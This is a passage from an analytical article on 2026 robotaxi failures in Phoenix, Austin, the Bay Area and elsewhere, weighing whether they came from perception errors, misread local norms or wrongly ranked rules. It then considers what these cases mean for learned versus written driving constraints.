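| Phoenix, April 2026: cars passed ramp-closure signs | Perception, possibly with closures missing from the map | Moderate |
| Bay Area, May 2026: cars drove between cones | Perception, wrong priority or both | Fairly high that it was one of these |
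| Closed freeway lanes, October and November 2026 | Perception | Moderate |
| Collision after an officer directed traffic | Perception, because the car lost sight of the officer | Moderate |
| California traffic break | Misread norm or missing rule | Low |
| Santa Monica collision | Possibly a misread norm about speed near schools | Very low |
| Flooded lanes | Wrong decision after detecting the water | Fairly high |
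| Austin railway crossings and wrong-way driving | Unknown; the map may have contributed to the wrong-way case | Very low |
| Tesla in Chinese bus lanes | Missing or misread local rule | Low to moderate |

Most of the firmer explanations for these failures come from Waymo's own reports. Waymo has the best access to the data, but it also has a reason to blame a specific software fault that it has already fixed. The NTSB's final report should give a more independent account of the Austin incidents.

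Only the traffic break and the Santa Monica collision may involve an unwritten norm, and both happened in areas where Waymo already had a lot of experience. None of these cases clearly shows a car misapplying a norm from another city.

### Bad manners leave few records

The lack of such cases is weak evidence that cars rarely make this kind of mistake, because officials mostly record violations and crashes. Austin's bus cameras, for example, are meant to catch one offence. A robotaxi gets no camera ticket for passing up a gap that every local driver would take, or for failing to let somebody merge.

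Witnesses don't reliably report even serious violations. Austin's bus drivers had not told the district about any of the Waymo cars that passed them, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. The district found the violations only when it reviewed the video. If trained bus drivers did not report a car that illegally passed children, other drivers are unlikely to report one that was merely slow to turn.

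Some hesitation reaches official records when it causes enough trouble. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported in March that Austin had documented 230 issues with self-driving cars since 2023, including blocked traffic and ignored police directions. But a car may block traffic because it lost its connection, misread a road closure or waited too long for a gap. The total doesn't separate these causes, so it can't show how often cars misjudged local customs.

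In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco left traffic lights dark, and Waymo cars stopped at junctions. Waymo said its cars can follow the written rule, which is to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but that many had sent confirmation requests to remote assistants and some had to wait for an answer. Human drivers at a busy dark junction also use eye contact, waves and small movements to decide who goes next. Some of the cars' uncertainty may therefore have been about what other drivers would do, though Waymo's explanation doesn't address this.

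Companies could measure discourtesy directly. Their cars could log how often drivers behind them honk, how many usable gaps they don't take, and how often other drivers have to brake for them. These figures would be most useful for the first months in a new city, compared with figures for the same software on similar roads in a city where the company already operates.

### What the cases mean for learned constraints

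A traffic break imposes a limit that constraint inference should be able to find. Drivers stay behind the patrol car even when they have room to pass and would save time by doing so, so the method could infer that passing is not allowed. It would need recordings of enough traffic breaks, which are rare, and a feature for the patrol car's lights. Without that feature, it might learn never to pass a slow car that changes lanes often.

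School buses are much harder for this approach. The strict formula allows no exceptions, and Austin has thousands of violations. A version that tolerates some violations might learn that drivers should usually stop, but the law requires them to stop every time. Developers can write this rule down, so they have little reason to infer it from how people drive.

A correct rule, however it got into the software, would not have prevented all the failures. A car that does not recognise cones cannot apply a restriction on entering coned-off lanes. On East Oltorf Street, the car had already stopped, but a false report about the bus's signals led it to continue. Waymo's separate check against traffic laws would not have helped if it relied on the same false report.

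Failures caused by wrong priorities are more relevant to the dispute over constraints. Clearing the way for a bus and waiting while children board are both sensible constraints, and the school-bus fault arose when the software ranked the first above the second. To learn the right ranking, a model would need recordings of drivers who faced both at once. With a rulebook, people could at least see the ranking before the car drove, although its writers could still get the ranking wrong or fail to anticipate the conflict.

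Koopman says he would expect a system that learns all its driving from data to have trouble with rare situations and unusual rules. He does not claim that this caused the Austin failures, and Waymo doesn't disclose in its recall reports whether engineers wrote the faulty priorities or a model learned them. We therefore can't tell from these cases whether learned constraints are safer than written ones. Researchers could compare the two by recreating East Oltorf Street in a simulator, first with no other traffic and then with four drivers passing the bus. A car with a reliable constraint should wait in both versions.
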